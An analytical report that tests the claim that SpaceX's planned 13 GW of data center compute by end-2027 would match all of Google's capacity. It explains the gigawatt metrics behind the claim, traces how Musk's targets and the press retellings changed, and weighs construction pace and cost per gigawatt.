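# SpaceX's 2027 Compute Plan Compared with All of Google's Data Center Capacity

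## What a gigawatt of data center capacity measures

SpaceX plans to have about 13 gigawatts (GW) of data center capacity by the end of 2027. According to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 3 November 2026), this would roughly equal everything Google had built from 1999 to 2026. The three analysts, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, considered the plan possible and said they had already identified more than 9 GW of the capacity.

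A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. A gigawatt is one billion watts, a rate of using or supplying electricity. Operators size data centers in watts because the available electricity and cooling determine how many machines of a given kind a site can run. But one can measure a site's power at several points between the chip and the power plant, and the results can differ by more than half. To tell whether 13 GW matches Google's total, one first has to know which of these points the 13 GW refers to.

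SpaceX, the rocket and satellite-internet company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, entered the data center business by absorbing xAI, Musk's AI developer. The merger took effect on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It gave SpaceX two complexes in and around Memphis, Tennessee, commonly called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. SpaceX held its initial public offering in June, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) describes it as the largest on record. According to Bavto (2026), who writes for the data center directory Baxtel, AI computing accounted for about $15.8 billion of SpaceX's $18.4 billion in capital spending in the second quarter of 2026.

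SpaceX also rents computing capacity to other companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1 under a contract that runs until May 2029. Google, whose capacity this report compares with SpaceX's plan, is also a customer. It agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for access to about 110,000 chips. Google is a hyperscaler, one of the few companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, that run data centers on the largest scale.

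SemiAnalysis publishes a newsletter and sells data. Hyperscalers, equipment vendors and investors buy its *Datacenter Industry Model*, which uses permits, property records and satellite images to track more than 6,000 facilities and over 200 companies, with forecasts to 2032. The charts in the November article draw on this model. The firm therefore has better evidence about construction sites than most commentators, but it also sells to people who are excited about the data center boom.

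The wording changed as others repeated the comparison. The Tom's Hardware headline *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime* replaced "roughly equivalent" with "more" and "capacity" with "compute", the industry's word for computing power. Hawkins (2026), in *SpaceX Might Build More AI Compute In 18 Months Than Google Has*, made it "AI compute". But a watt is a unit of electrical power, and chips differ in how much computing they do per watt.

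### From the chip to the power plant

The smallest load is the accelerator, a chip made for AI calculations, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Nvidia rates its H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at up to 700 watts. An accelerator works only as part of a server, which also contains ordinary processors, memory and power supplies. Network switches connect the servers.

Colossus 1 offers a rough measure of how much power the equipment around a GPU adds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI sites from satellite images and public documents, puts the computing equipment there at 340 megawatts (MW, millions of watts). Bavto reports more than 220,000 GPUs. That is about 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, roughly twice what an H100 draws by itself. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter, assumes 1.4 to 2.0 kilowatts per processor, with everything included,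 for the newer Nvidia chips that SpaceX was installing in the autumn of 2026.

Critical IT power is the electricity that a data center can deliver to its computing equipment, whether or not that equipment is installed. The building's transformers, distribution gear and cooling plant determine this limit. The SemiAnalysis dataset counts capacity this way. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a similar measure, "IT power", as the peak power draw of the IT equipment, so it depends on what equipment is installed. The two figures are roughly equal when a hall is full.

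The two can differ for months while a data hall waits for chips. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that the Colossus 2 building would soon be ready and that Nvidia had set chips aside for xAI, but that xAI still had to raise the money to pay for them.

A data center draws more electricity than its computers do. Chillers, pumps and fans remove the heat, every conversion of voltage loses a little, and somebody has to keep the lights on. Facility power is the total. The industry expresses the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the electricity a facility uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. It follows that

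facility power = critical IT power × PUE.

A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Historically, about 60 percent of a data center's electricity went to computing and 40 percent to everything else, according to MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), a bank's briefing on the industry. That split corresponds to a PUE of about 1.67. Google's fleet averaged a much lower 1.09 in 2024, a figure that *Data Center Intelligence*, an online capacity model, takes from Google's environmental report.

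Thirteen gigawatts of critical IT power would need about 14.2 GW of facility power at Google's PUE and 21.7 GW at the historical one. If a company instead announced 13 GW of facility power, it would have room for 11.9 GW of computers at Google's PUE and 7.8 GW at the historical one.

(A published PUE is normally an average over a year. Cooling works hardest on the hottest afternoons, and a site needs enough electrical equipment for those afternoons, so the formula with an annual PUE slightly understates the peak.)

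Finally, a data center gets its electricity from a grid connection or from turbines, engines or fuel cells on the site. Generating capacity, the maximum output of that on-site equipment, is usually the largest figure, because turbines break down and need maintenance, and a site without a strong grid connection has to own spares. Bavto reports that SpaceX is replacing temporary turbines for Colossus 2 with a permanent gas plant of roughly 1.2 GW in Southaven, Mississippi, which does not mean the site will have 1.2 GW of chips.

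Power supply usually exceeds data center capacity, but it can fall short while a company is still building. Knuhtsen and colleagues count more than 9 GW of SpaceX data center capacity on the way, but only a little over 8 GW of power supply under Musk's control. They explain that SpaceX builds so fast that it often settles on a source of electricity after construction has started. A generation figure for an unfinished program may therefore be higher or lower than the load it will eventually serve.

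### SpaceX's nameplate compute

SpaceX reports its progress using its own metric, defined in its registration statement of 3 June 2026 as "nameplate compute draw". The company multiplies the number of GPUs installed in its data centers at the end of a period by "their respective all-in power draw". The figure excludes cooling, distribution losses, lighting, security systems and other overhead. SpaceX warns that it reflects installed capacity, not actual consumption or use. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the second-quarter report keeps the same definition. In October, SpaceX shortened the name to "nameplate compute".

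On this measure SpaceX had 0.3 GW at the end of 2024 and 0.8 GW at the end of 2025. It reported 1.0 GW at the end of March 2026, 1.4 GW at the end of June and 1.7 GW at the end of September.

This measure is stricter than most gigawatt figures because an empty hall adds nothing to it, but as worded it counts a GPU in full even if the GPU is in a rack waiting for electricity. The definition also does not itemize "all-in". The term probably means the chip plus its share of the server and the network, but what it includes could change the GPU count substantially. Across the Cape Fear estimate's range of 1.4 to 2.0 kilowatts per GPU, 13 GW is anywhere from about 9.3 million GPUs down to 6.5 million. Cape Fear Advisors add that the measure is outside the audited accounts and used only by SpaceX, so it is better suited to comparison with its own past values than with other companies' figures.

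After the August earnings call, Bavto complained that SpaceX had not defined nameplate compute on the call or said how its nameplate figure relates to critical IT power. Both points are accurate, but the first is weaker because SpaceX had defined the term in its registration statement two months earlier.

SpaceX states its plans in yet another measure, power and cooling capacity, which listeners can easily confuse with computing capacity. On the August call, Musk gave a "tentative target" of 20 GW of power and cooling capacity by the end of 2027, and said that with delays the company would probably land near 15 GW, as Fortune (2026) reported. On the same call, he put computing at the end of 2027 closer to 10 GW than to 5. The figures are consistent because SpaceX means to build power and cooling well ahead of computing. GPUs cost much more than the equipment that powers and cools them, and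 SpaceX does not want them to sit idle for lack of a transformer. Bavto notes that Musk gave the 15 GW figure "at the power plant level", and that no one on the call explained how to convert it into gigawatts of computing.

The 13 GW in the Google comparison is a figure for compute. On the next earnings call, on 20 October, Musk said he would be surprised if SpaceX had less than 13 GW of compute by the end of 2027, and he separately described a plan for 20 GW of additional power and cooling. Cape Fear Advisors chart the 13 GW as nameplate compute, but Knuhtsen and colleagues call it "datacenter capacity", and their firm's dataset records critical IT power. If SpaceX overbuilds its halls as it intends, its critical IT power at the end of 2027 will be higher than its nameplate compute, so comparing its nameplate compute with Google's critical IT power would make SpaceX look smaller than it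 is. That assumes the chips arrive as planned. If they are late, the halls could reach 13 GW while nameplate compute is still well below that.

A capacity figure in gigawatts can mislead if it doesn't specify what is being measured. Musk said that Colossus 2 offered 1 GW when it opened in January 2026. *Musk: SpaceX Is Actively Seeking More AI Compute Customers* (2026), a reposted trade-press article, reports that satellite images from that month showed enough cooling for about 350 MW. The repost is weak evidence, but SpaceX's own filing also suggests that Colossus 2 had less than 1 GW. It gives 1.0 GW of nameplate compute for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined at the end of March. Colossus 1 accounts for about a third of a gigawatt, so Colossus 2 would have had about two thirds, two months after the launch. Perhaps Musk meant the site's eventual power supply.

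### One site, four figures

To compare the measures, suppose a company has installed chips and servers that draw 1,000 MW at full load, in halls that could serve 1,100 MW. The site has a PUE of 1.2, and the company has bought 30 percent more generation than the full site needs.

| Measure | Calculation | Figure (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate compute | chips installed × all-in draw | 1,000 |
| Critical IT power | what the halls can deliver | 1,100 |
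| Facility power | 1,100 × 1.2 | 1,320 |
| Generating capacity | 1,320 × 1.3 | 1,716 |

The company could accurately report any of the four figures. The last is 72 percent higher than the first, though both describe the same site. If the company reported its turbine capacity and a rival with an identical site reported nameplate compute, readers would wrongly conclude that the company was far ahead. At these ratios, 13 GW of generation would correspond to about 7.6 GW of installed chips.

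Outsiders often have to guess which row of the table a published figure belongs to. OpenAI has disclosed its computing in gigawatts, an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks this most likely means IT power. When Anthropic announced that Colossus 1 would give it more than 300 MW, Epoch AI wrote "presumably IT power". Both guesses look reasonable, and the second fits Epoch AI's estimate for the site. But if OpenAI's figure were facility power at a PUE of 1.2, its IT power would be only about 1.6 GW.

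### Power and energy

None of the four figures measures a site's annual electricity consumption, which is energy, or power multiplied by time. A constant load of 1 GW uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), over the 8,760 hours of a year. No real site runs at full capacity all year. At an average load of 80 percent, the same gigawatt of capacity would use about 7.0 TWh.

Estimating capacity from annual energy use is more error-prone than estimating energy use from capacity. A company that used 8.76 TWh in a year drew an average of 1 GW, but its capacity must be higher by an unknown margin to cover peaks and idle equipment. If the company grew during the year, it also ended the year with more capacity than the annual average suggests.

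Battery capacity can be misread in the same way. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that SpaceX is installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries at Colossus 2. That figure measures stored energy, enough to supply a 1 GW load for just under six hours. It does not show how many chips the site can run day to day.

### Installed, under construction, contracted, planned

A capacity figure in gigawatts should also come with a date. The SemiAnalysis dataset tracks each site through land and permits, groundbreaking, construction of the shell, fitting-out, the arrival of electricity at the building, and a live computing load. Public statements rarely give this much detail. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish capacity that is installed, under construction, contracted or only planned.

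In autumn 2026, SpaceX had 1.7 GW of nameplate compute installed. SemiAnalysis saw 3.6 GW under construction and had identified more than 9 GW in all, and the plan was for 13 GW. The sum of these figures, more than 27 GW, is meaningless because the 3.6 GW is presumably part of the 9 GW, the plan includes all of it, and the installed figure is in a different unit from the construction figures.

Contracted capacity is hard to count because a contract can precede the hardware and two companies can count the same machines. SpaceX announced the Google deal in June 2026 for service from October, so for four months those GPUs were contracted capacity whether or not they had been installed. From October they could appear both in SpaceX's installed total and in a count of the computing Google uses. At the Cape Fear estimate of power per processor, the 110,000 GPUs come to between 0.15 and 0.22 GW,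 too little to affect a comparison at 13 GW. Such arrangements are common, though, so SemiAnalysis splits each hyperscaler's capacity into what it built, what it leases and what it rents as a cloud service.

The share of planned computing capacity that is already operating varies widely. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks announced purchases of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300. It found 100,128 deployed (just under 5 percent of the total), 308,640 being installed and 1.66 million only announced. The index must be incomplete, since SpaceX alone spoke in October of bringing about 200,000 GB300s online every month, but it shows that a list of AI projects can consist mostly of announcements. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, most of the listed capacity is already operating. Baxtel lists 9,918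 MW in operation there, 1,894 MW under construction and 80 MW planned.

A capacity figure can also mean either what a company adds in a period or its total at the end. In an earlier article, SemiAnalysis reported that Musk aimed to add 6 to 8 GW during 2027, and it expected SpaceX's total to reach about 10 GW by the end of that year. In the October figures, SpaceX expected to have roughly 3 GW at the end of 2026, and Musk was "highly confident" of adding another 10 GW in 2027. That would bring the total to about 13 GW at the end of 2027, including everything xAI had installed before SpaceX bought it.

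## The case for the comparison and how it was computed

SemiAnalysis had argued since August that SpaceX could reach 10 GW in 2027, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that many people told them this was impossible. SpaceX then raised its figure to about 13 GW, and in their 3 November article they answered the doubters with the Google comparison. By their account, 13 GW would also be the most data center capacity any company had ever built in a year and a half. They called this possible but did not predict it.

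The analysts compared SpaceX's plan with an estimate of Google's existing capacity. SemiAnalysis tracks Google's capacity site by site, but SpaceX's 13 GW figure came from Musk, and the firm had identified sites for only 9 GW of it, or about 70 percent. The firm's database covers both companies, so it could have counted them in the same unit, but it lost some of that advantage by taking SpaceX's figure from an earnings call. The sentence that compares the two companies gives no gigawatt figure for Google. "Roughly equivalent" implies that the analysts put Google near 13 GW, but "roughly" could easily cover anything from 12 to 14.

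The comparison caught on because SpaceX would add more capacity each month than Google has averaged per year. Google's 13 gigawatts, spread over 28 calendar years, come to less than half a gigawatt a year. That average favors SpaceX because it includes the years when Google was a small company with a few racks of servers.

The claim of a record depends on how much everyone else builds. Two weeks earlier, *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) had forecast more than 50 GW of new data centers worldwide in 2027. An extra 10 GW at SpaceX would be about a fifth of that. The forecast was a reply to Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter, who had said on a podcast that only about 25 GW would get built. If Gerstner is right, SpaceX's 10 GW would be two fifths of the world's new capacity, which is hard to believe of a company that had 1.7 GW in September. So anyone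 who accepts the SpaceX forecast more or less has to accept *Datacenters 2027* and its optimistic forecast for the whole industry.

SpaceX's lead over its rivals could also be small. Three days after SpaceX's August earnings call, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) estimated in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* that the company would spend $300 billion to $500 billion in 2027, at $50 billion per gigawatt. They expected Amazon's cloud division and Google to spend on the same scale. If so, each may add nearly as many gigawatts as SpaceX in 2027, even if all three add more than in any earlier year.

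SemiAnalysis bases its judgment of "possible" partly on its track record. On 23 June, six weeks before SpaceX's first earnings call, it told clients that an order for an additional 5 to 10 GW in 2027 was circulating among suppliers. In September 2025 it had called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt data center. It now expects that complex to add about 2 GW in just under a year, nearly twice the size of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. I would give the June note the most weight because it came before Musk had said anything in public, and he then named figures of the same size. The note is good evidence that SpaceX intended to buy the equipment, but much weaker evidence that the equipment will be running by the end of 2027.

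The August article also argued that large blocks of computing at short notice are scarce, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought customers would pay SpaceX up to $50 billion per gigawatt per year for them. At that price, a gigawatt pays for itself in about a year, so each site could help finance the next. SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, likewise told investors in August that new computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year. But according to the August article, Anthropic and Google can cancel their SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice, and nobody knows whether the price will hold once SpaceX and its competitors have added tens of gigawatts.

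### SpaceX's targets from August to October 2026

Musk gave the earliest of these targets on the call of 4 August. According to SpaceX's edited transcript (2026), he expected to end 2026 with over 2 GW of compute. He said "cumulative compute online" at the end of 2027 would probably be several times higher, and might be closer to 10 GW than to 5. Taken literally, the latter means anything above 7.5 GW. Johnsen repeated the 2 GW figure but gave no number for 2027.

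Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, then asked Musk to confirm that he meant 10 GW of nameplate compute (installed chips multiplied by their all-in power draw) and to say how confident he was about permits, chips and turbines. Musk did not dispute the unit, but he answered with a different quantity. He gave a "tentative target" of 20 GW for the power, cooling and electrical equipment that SpaceX wanted online by the end of 2027. He then assumed that perhaps a quarter of the projects would run late, which gave the 15 GW he thought more likely. The 15 GW is probably not based on forecasts for individual sites. On chips, he said only that SpaceX had an understanding with Nvidia to receive a very significant share of its GPUs in 2027.

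Musk gave the 20 GW figure in reply to a question about 10 GW, so listeners could easily mistake it for a higher compute target. Sataua's (2026) Fortune report, *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors*, moved straight from the 2 GW of compute to the 20 GW of power and cooling, said that Musk "went further", and left out the 10 GW. Trade publications were more careful. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* distinguished installed GPU capacity from the larger infrastructure target. Bavto (2026) put both in one table but noted that the power-and-cooling row was not directly comparable with the others.

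The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027* also omits Musk's hedge, "closer to", and gives his target as 10 GW of compute. The figures match the August call. Seven times the 1.4 GW that SpaceX had at the end of June is 9.8 GW, so the 10 GW is again a total. The headline also mentions revenue of up to $500 billion, which is 10 GW at $50 a watt, the top of the range that Musk guessed on the call.

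On the 20 October call, Musk raised the figures to roughly 3 GW of compute at the end of 2026 and at least 13 GW a year later. Cape Fear Advisors, which read three published transcripts, reports that the 3 GW might turn out to be 2.5 GW and that Musk saw a small but "non-zero" possibility of more than 20 GW of compute in 2027.

The Chinese financial site 金融界 carried Musk's remarks at length in *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). He adds there that the chance of exceeding 20 GW of compute used to be zero, and he describes a plan to add 20 GW of power and cooling during 2027 so that neither would limit the chips. This goal was larger than the one in August, when 20 GW was the total SpaceX hoped to have online by the end of 2027, including existing capacity. By late October, then, "20 GW" could mean the August total for power and cooling, the October addition, or the amount of compute that Musk considered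 a long shot.

In eleven weeks, Musk's minimum forecast for the end of 2027 rose from about 7.5 GW to 13 GW. SpaceX's installed compute rose by 0.3 GW in the whole third quarter, so the increase was mostly in what SpaceX expected to build. The new target could still be right, since SpaceX may have secured sites and chips in the meantime that had not yet shown up as installed GPUs.

### Three plus ten

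Musk's wording confirms that the 13 GW is a total. In the version 金融界 carried, he calls the 10 GW an increment and then introduces the 13 GW with "in other words". The total assumes that SpaceX ends 2026 with 3 GW, the top of his range. If it ends the year with 2.5 GW, adding 10 GW would bring it to 12.5 GW, and it would need to add 10.5 GW to reach 13 GW. Cape Fear Advisors therefore work with additions of 10 to 10.5 GW.

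SemiAnalysis was less clear. Knuhtsen and colleagues write of "~13GW in 2027", which sounds like one year's construction, but also of matching Google "in just 1.5 years", which sounds like 18 months' worth. Musk's wording could also be misread. Cape Fear quotes him as saying he would be surprised if SpaceX "brought on" less than 13 GW by the end of 2027, and a listener who had missed his previous sentence could take that to mean new capacity.

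The firm had already used "in 2027" loosely in August. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put SpaceX on track for about 10 GW by the end of 2027, but later in the same article they asked whether it could build more than 10 GW in that year alone. These are different plans, because going from 2 GW to a total of 10 GW takes only 8 GW of construction. They also attributed to Musk a figure of 6 to 8 GW of additions, which does not appear in the transcript of the August call. Presumably they subtracted the 2 GW that SpaceX expected to have already from a total of 8 to 10 GW.

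If so, the planned additions for 2027 rose from 6–8 GW in August to 10–10.5 GW in October, an increase of 25 to 75 percent. Someone who assumed that "10 GW" meant the same quantity in both months would have missed the increase.

The possible readings imply quite different rates of construction:

| Reading of the 13 GW | GW added | Months | GW per month | Total at end of 2027 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
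| Total, counted from 30 June 2026 (1.4 GW installed) | 11.6 | 18 | 0.64 | 13 |
| Total, counted from 30 September 2026 (1.7 GW installed) | 11.3 | 15 | 0.75 | 13 |
| Total, counted from the end of 2026 (2.5 to 3 GW expected) | 10 to 10.5 | 12 | 0.83 to 0.88 | 13 |
| 13 GW of additions from 30 June 2026 | 13 | 18 | 0.72 | 14.4 |
| 13 GW of additions in 2027 alone | 13 | 12 | 1.08 | 15.5 to 16 |

The count from 30 June fits the November article best. Knuhtsen and colleagues do not say when their year and a half begins, but 18 months from the article's publication would run into May 2028. To match both "1.5 years" and "2027", the period has to start in the middle of 2026.

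On that count, SpaceX builds 11.6 GW in the 18 months. xAI had already installed the other 1.4 GW, starting in 2024. If Google's total is exactly 13 GW, SpaceX would build the equivalent of 89 percent of it in that period, and would match it only by counting the earlier capacity. I don't think this invalidates the comparison, because "roughly" allows for a gap of 11 percent. But it leaves less room for other errors, such as Google having 15 GW instead of 13.

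(Reading the 13 GW as additions would also change the bill. Cape Fear Advisors derive a minimum cost of $22.5 billion per gigawatt from SpaceX's own spending guidance, and so price the 2027 additions at no less than $225 billion. Thirteen gigawatts of additions would come to at least $292 billion.)

On any of these readings, SpaceX has to add capacity much faster. It added 1.0 GW in the twelve months to the end of June 2026, or about 0.08 GW a month. In October Musk said it was bringing roughly 200,000 GB300 chips online every month. One transcript gives the figure as 20,000 in a later answer, but two others give 220,000, and Cape Fear reject the low figure because it is inconsistent with the capacity SpaceX was reporting. They estimate that 200,000 to 220,000 chips amount to 0.28 to 0.44 GW.

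Three months at that rate, on top of the 1.7 GW installed at the end of September, gives 2.5 to 3.0 GW. That is exactly Musk's range for the end of 2026, so his year-end forecast and his chip count agree. (They agree less well with the end of October. Two transcripts have Johnsen putting SpaceX at nearly 2.2 GW by then, the third at nearly 2, and the chip count fits the lower number better.)

At the same rate, SpaceX would have between 6 and 8 GW by the end of 2027. To reach 13 GW, it would have to add capacity in 2027 at an average of two to three times the monthly rate Musk described for late 2026.

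According to 金融界, Musk expects to keep up the pace of 200,000 chips a month in 2027, mostly with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems. That is 2.4 million chips in a year. To account for 10 GW, each would have to draw about 4.2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, which is more than twice the top of Cape Fear's range for current chips. Vera Rubin systems may well draw more power per chip, but probably not that much more, so SpaceX will probably also have to install many more chips each month. Perhaps Musk plans to do that and meant "pace" only as a minimum.

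### How the press retold it

The Tom's Hardware article appeared two days after SemiAnalysis's. Its headline uses "more", but its text uses "as much". SemiAnalysis supports only "as much", and on the 11.6 GW count SpaceX would build slightly less than 13 GW in the period. The headline also describes analysts as calling the target "realistic", which is stronger than "possible". The body is more cautious and describes the plan as doable if the stars align.

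Tom's Hardware also changed the starting point by describing the 10 GW as an addition to SpaceX's "existing 3 GW". SpaceX did not have 3 GW on 5 November. It had reported 1.7 GW for the end of September, and 3 GW was the most Musk expected it to have two months later. The mistake makes SpaceX look further along than it was. If 3 GW already existed, SpaceX would be adding only 10 GW, about three quarters of 13 GW, and the claim that it would build as much as Google in a year and a half would no longer follow from the article's numbers.

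Tom's Hardware also mistakenly credited the analysis to "Semiaccurate", a different publication that also covers the chip industry.

Three weeks later Hawkins, writing for the technology site BGR, reported the main calculation correctly. He wrote that SpaceX would add 10 GW in 2027, for a total of around 13 GW, and would build as much data center capacity in 18 months as Google built between 1999 and 2026. He also called the 9 GW that SemiAnalysis had identified "potential capacity", which is fair because the sites are at very different stages.

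The problem is again the headline, which refers to "AI compute". Musk measures compute in gigawatts, and the phrase makes little difference for SpaceX because the company builds its data centers for AI. Google's data centers also run Search, YouTube and its general cloud business. A comparison of AI computing alone would exclude the machines used for those services, so Google's total would be smaller than the gigawatt figure SemiAnalysis used. The headline's claim is therefore different from the original, and might be easier for SpaceX to meet if only watts are counted.

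BGR's summary for search engines also presents the comparison as SpaceX's own bold claim, though the analysts made it. The summary says SpaceX intends to outbuild Google "within the next year and a half". Counted from 26 November 2026, that period ends in late May 2028, almost five months after Musk's target.

Of these headlines, the French one stays closest to SemiAnalysis. In *Invraisemblable*, written for the technology site Clubic, Rochefort (2026) writes that SpaceX wants to build "the same capacity" as Google in 18 months. The summary beneath the headline gives 19 months, against Google's 27 years. Nineteen months is correct if the count starts on 1 June 2026, and it hardly affects the result, since 11.6 GW over 19 months is 0.61 GW a month instead of 0.64.

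## The case against the comparison

Knuhtsen and colleagues do not name the people who called SpaceX's plan impossible. Critics who sign their work mostly write about the money, and a few about the speed of construction. The objection to the comparison itself follows from the figures, though it has no well-known advocate.

### A target against a standing fleet

Most of Google's capacity already exists, while most of SpaceX's 13 GW is a forecast. SpaceX had installed 1.7 GW by 30 September 2026, or 13 percent of its target. It expects to have 2.5 to 3 GW at the end of 2026, about a fifth of Google's total if that total is 13 GW. A year later it may have 13 GW, but Google is building too, so the plan would bring SpaceX level only if Google stopped. If Google added 5 GW in 2027, for example, it would have 18 GW at the end of the year, and SpaceX would have 72 percent as much.

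Planned capacity can also arrive late. In August, Musk assumed that a quarter of power and cooling projects would be late, but he made no such allowance in October. If a quarter of the 10 GW planned for 2027 came late, SpaceX would end the year with 10 to 10.5 GW, or about four fifths of 13 GW.

None of this makes the SemiAnalysis sentence false. It uses Google's 2026 total to convey the size of SpaceX's plan and does not mean that SpaceX will overtake Google.

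### From 0.3 to 2.5 gigawatts a quarter

SpaceX's record is the best evidence against the plan. Its nameplate compute grew by 1.1 GW in the year to September 2026, from 0.6 GW to 1.7 GW. To meet the year-end forecast it gave investors, reported in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026), SpaceX would have to add 0.8 to 1.3 GW in the fourth quarter alone.

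| Quarter | GW added | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.2 | reported |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.2 | reported |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.4 | reported |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 0.3 | reported |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 0.8 to 1.3 | guidance |
| Average quarter of 2027 | 2.5 to 2.6 | needed to reach 13 GW |

To meet its 2027 plan, SpaceX would have to add more than twice as much capacity in an average quarter as it added in the whole year to September. It is supposed to add about three to four times as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third. Even if it does, it would have to add two to three times that fourth-quarter amount in an average quarter of 2027.

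SpaceX is unlikely to add the same amount every quarter, so it is fairer to assume that its additions grow by a constant percentage from the fourth quarter of 2026 onward. To meet the plan, they would have to grow by 28 percent a quarter if SpaceX adds 1.3 GW in that first quarter, and by 54 percent if it adds 0.8 GW. SpaceX would then have 5.6 to 6.8 GW at the end of June 2027 and would add 3.5 to 4.5 GW in the last quarter of 2027 alone. If the whole program ran one quarter late, SpaceX would end 2027 with 8.5 to 9.5 GW.

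(The June figure offers an early check. With less than 5 GW in the middle of 2027, SpaceX would have to add more than 8 GW in six months.)

The forecast for the end of October implied that SpaceX would add 0.3 to 0.5 GW that month, depending on which transcript is used. That is at least as much as it added in the entire third quarter. GPUs tend to arrive in batches once a hall is ready, so one slow quarter is probably a poor guide to the underlying pace. But even reaching the top of the fourth-quarter guidance would show only that SpaceX can install 1.3 GW in three months.

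SpaceX also seems short of staff. In early October, an internal email offered employees 20 percent extra pay for six-week assignments in Memphis or Southaven, according to a Business Insider report cited by EconoTimes. SpaceX knows those two locations best, and the plan needs several more sites.

Brad Gerstner of Altimeter is the best-known doubter about pace, but his argument concerns the whole industry. In response to an earlier SemiAnalysis forecast of 43 GW for 2027, he offered a "hunch" of about 25 GW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues replied in October that 40 campuses, totaling more than 24 GW, were in an advanced stage of construction and due in 2027. Those campuses alone would nearly reach Gerstner's total, so his figure looks too low. The reply helps SpaceX less, because SemiAnalysis counted 3.6 GW of SpaceX capacity under construction in November, just over a third of what the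 company wants to add in 2027. Some of that 3.6 GW may also go into service before 2027.

A few months before the 13 GW target, even forecasters sympathetic to SpaceX expected much less. NextBigFuture's *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center* reports that the bank forecast 8 GW by 2028. The post also calls 8 GW "very doable", but for 2028 to 2030. Both forecasts predate the 13 GW target, so neither is a judgment of it.

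### What a gigawatt costs

Greg Collins, who publishes Cape Fear Advisors, gives the most careful version of the argument about money. He uses SpaceX's own figures to derive lower and upper bounds on the cost of a gigawatt.

The lower bound starts from the guidance for the fourth quarter of 2026, when SpaceX expects to spend $35 billion to $40 billion on capital projects of every kind. Collins takes the low end and keeps only the share that went to SpaceX's AI segment in the third quarter, which works out at roughly 84 percent. He then divides by the largest addition the guidance allows:

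$35 billion × 0.84 ÷ 1.3 GW ≈ $22.5 billion per GW.

The upper bound divides everything SpaceX had spent on AI by the end of September by everything it had installed:

$58.8 billion ÷ 1.7 GW ≈ $34.5 billion per GW.

For 2027, ten gigawatts of additions at the lower bound cost $225 billion, and 10.5 GW at the upper bound cost about $362 billion.

The upper bound is too high because the $58.8 billion includes sites that SpaceX had not finished. The lower bound is probably too low because it pairs the smallest spending figure with the largest addition, and because some equipment isn't counted in capital spending. Cape Fear Advisors found that $3.9 billion of equipment arrived through leases and other financing in the first half of 2026, and that SpaceX's unpaid bills rose by $5.0 billion in the third quarter. Some of the chips installed in the fourth quarter may also have been in SpaceX's accounts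 already.

Costs at other companies support the same conclusion. Cape Fear Advisors puts equipment at the cloud company Nscale at $28.1 billion per gigawatt, and the full cost of its Monarch site at about $37 billion. A Goldman Sachs note gives $30 billion for CoreWeave, which also rents out GPUs. SpaceX's lower bound is a fifth to nearly two fifths below these figures. Part of the gap may be a real saving, because SpaceX says it builds faster than others and supplies its own power, and even casts turbine blades itself.

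SemiAnalysis's round figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues did not derive from SpaceX's accounts, gives a higher total cost. It presumably covers a complete new site with the newer Vera Rubin chips, including equipment that SpaceX leases. It is the most that the fourth-quarter guidance could imply, since spending $40 billion on 0.8 GW works out to $50 billion per gigawatt.

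| Cost per GW | 10 to 10.5 GW in 2027 | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| $22.5 billion (Cape Fear, lower bound) | $225–236 billion | $56–59 billion |
| $34.5 billion (Cape Fear, upper bound) | $345–362 billion | $86–91 billion |
| $50 billion (SemiAnalysis) | $500–525 billion | $125–131 billion |

SpaceX spent $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It would have to spend almost three times as much in every quarter of 2027 at the lower bound, and more than six times as much at the SemiAnalysis price. Its fourth-quarter guidance of $35 billion to $40 billion would close a good part of that gap. SpaceX's previous spending guidance was accurate. In August it said third-quarter spending would be "very similar" to the second quarter's $18.4 billion.

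### Where the money could come from

SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, 195 percent more than in the second, though the total includes advertising, the Grok models and the newly acquired coding tool Cursor. *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) puts the whole company's adjusted earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization at $8.8 billion for the quarter. Four such quarters would total $35 billion, about a sixth of the lowest estimate for 2027, and SpaceX also has to pay for rockets and satellites. By late August, Cape Fear Advisors had counted $430 billion of announced plans across the company, up from $235 billion in May.

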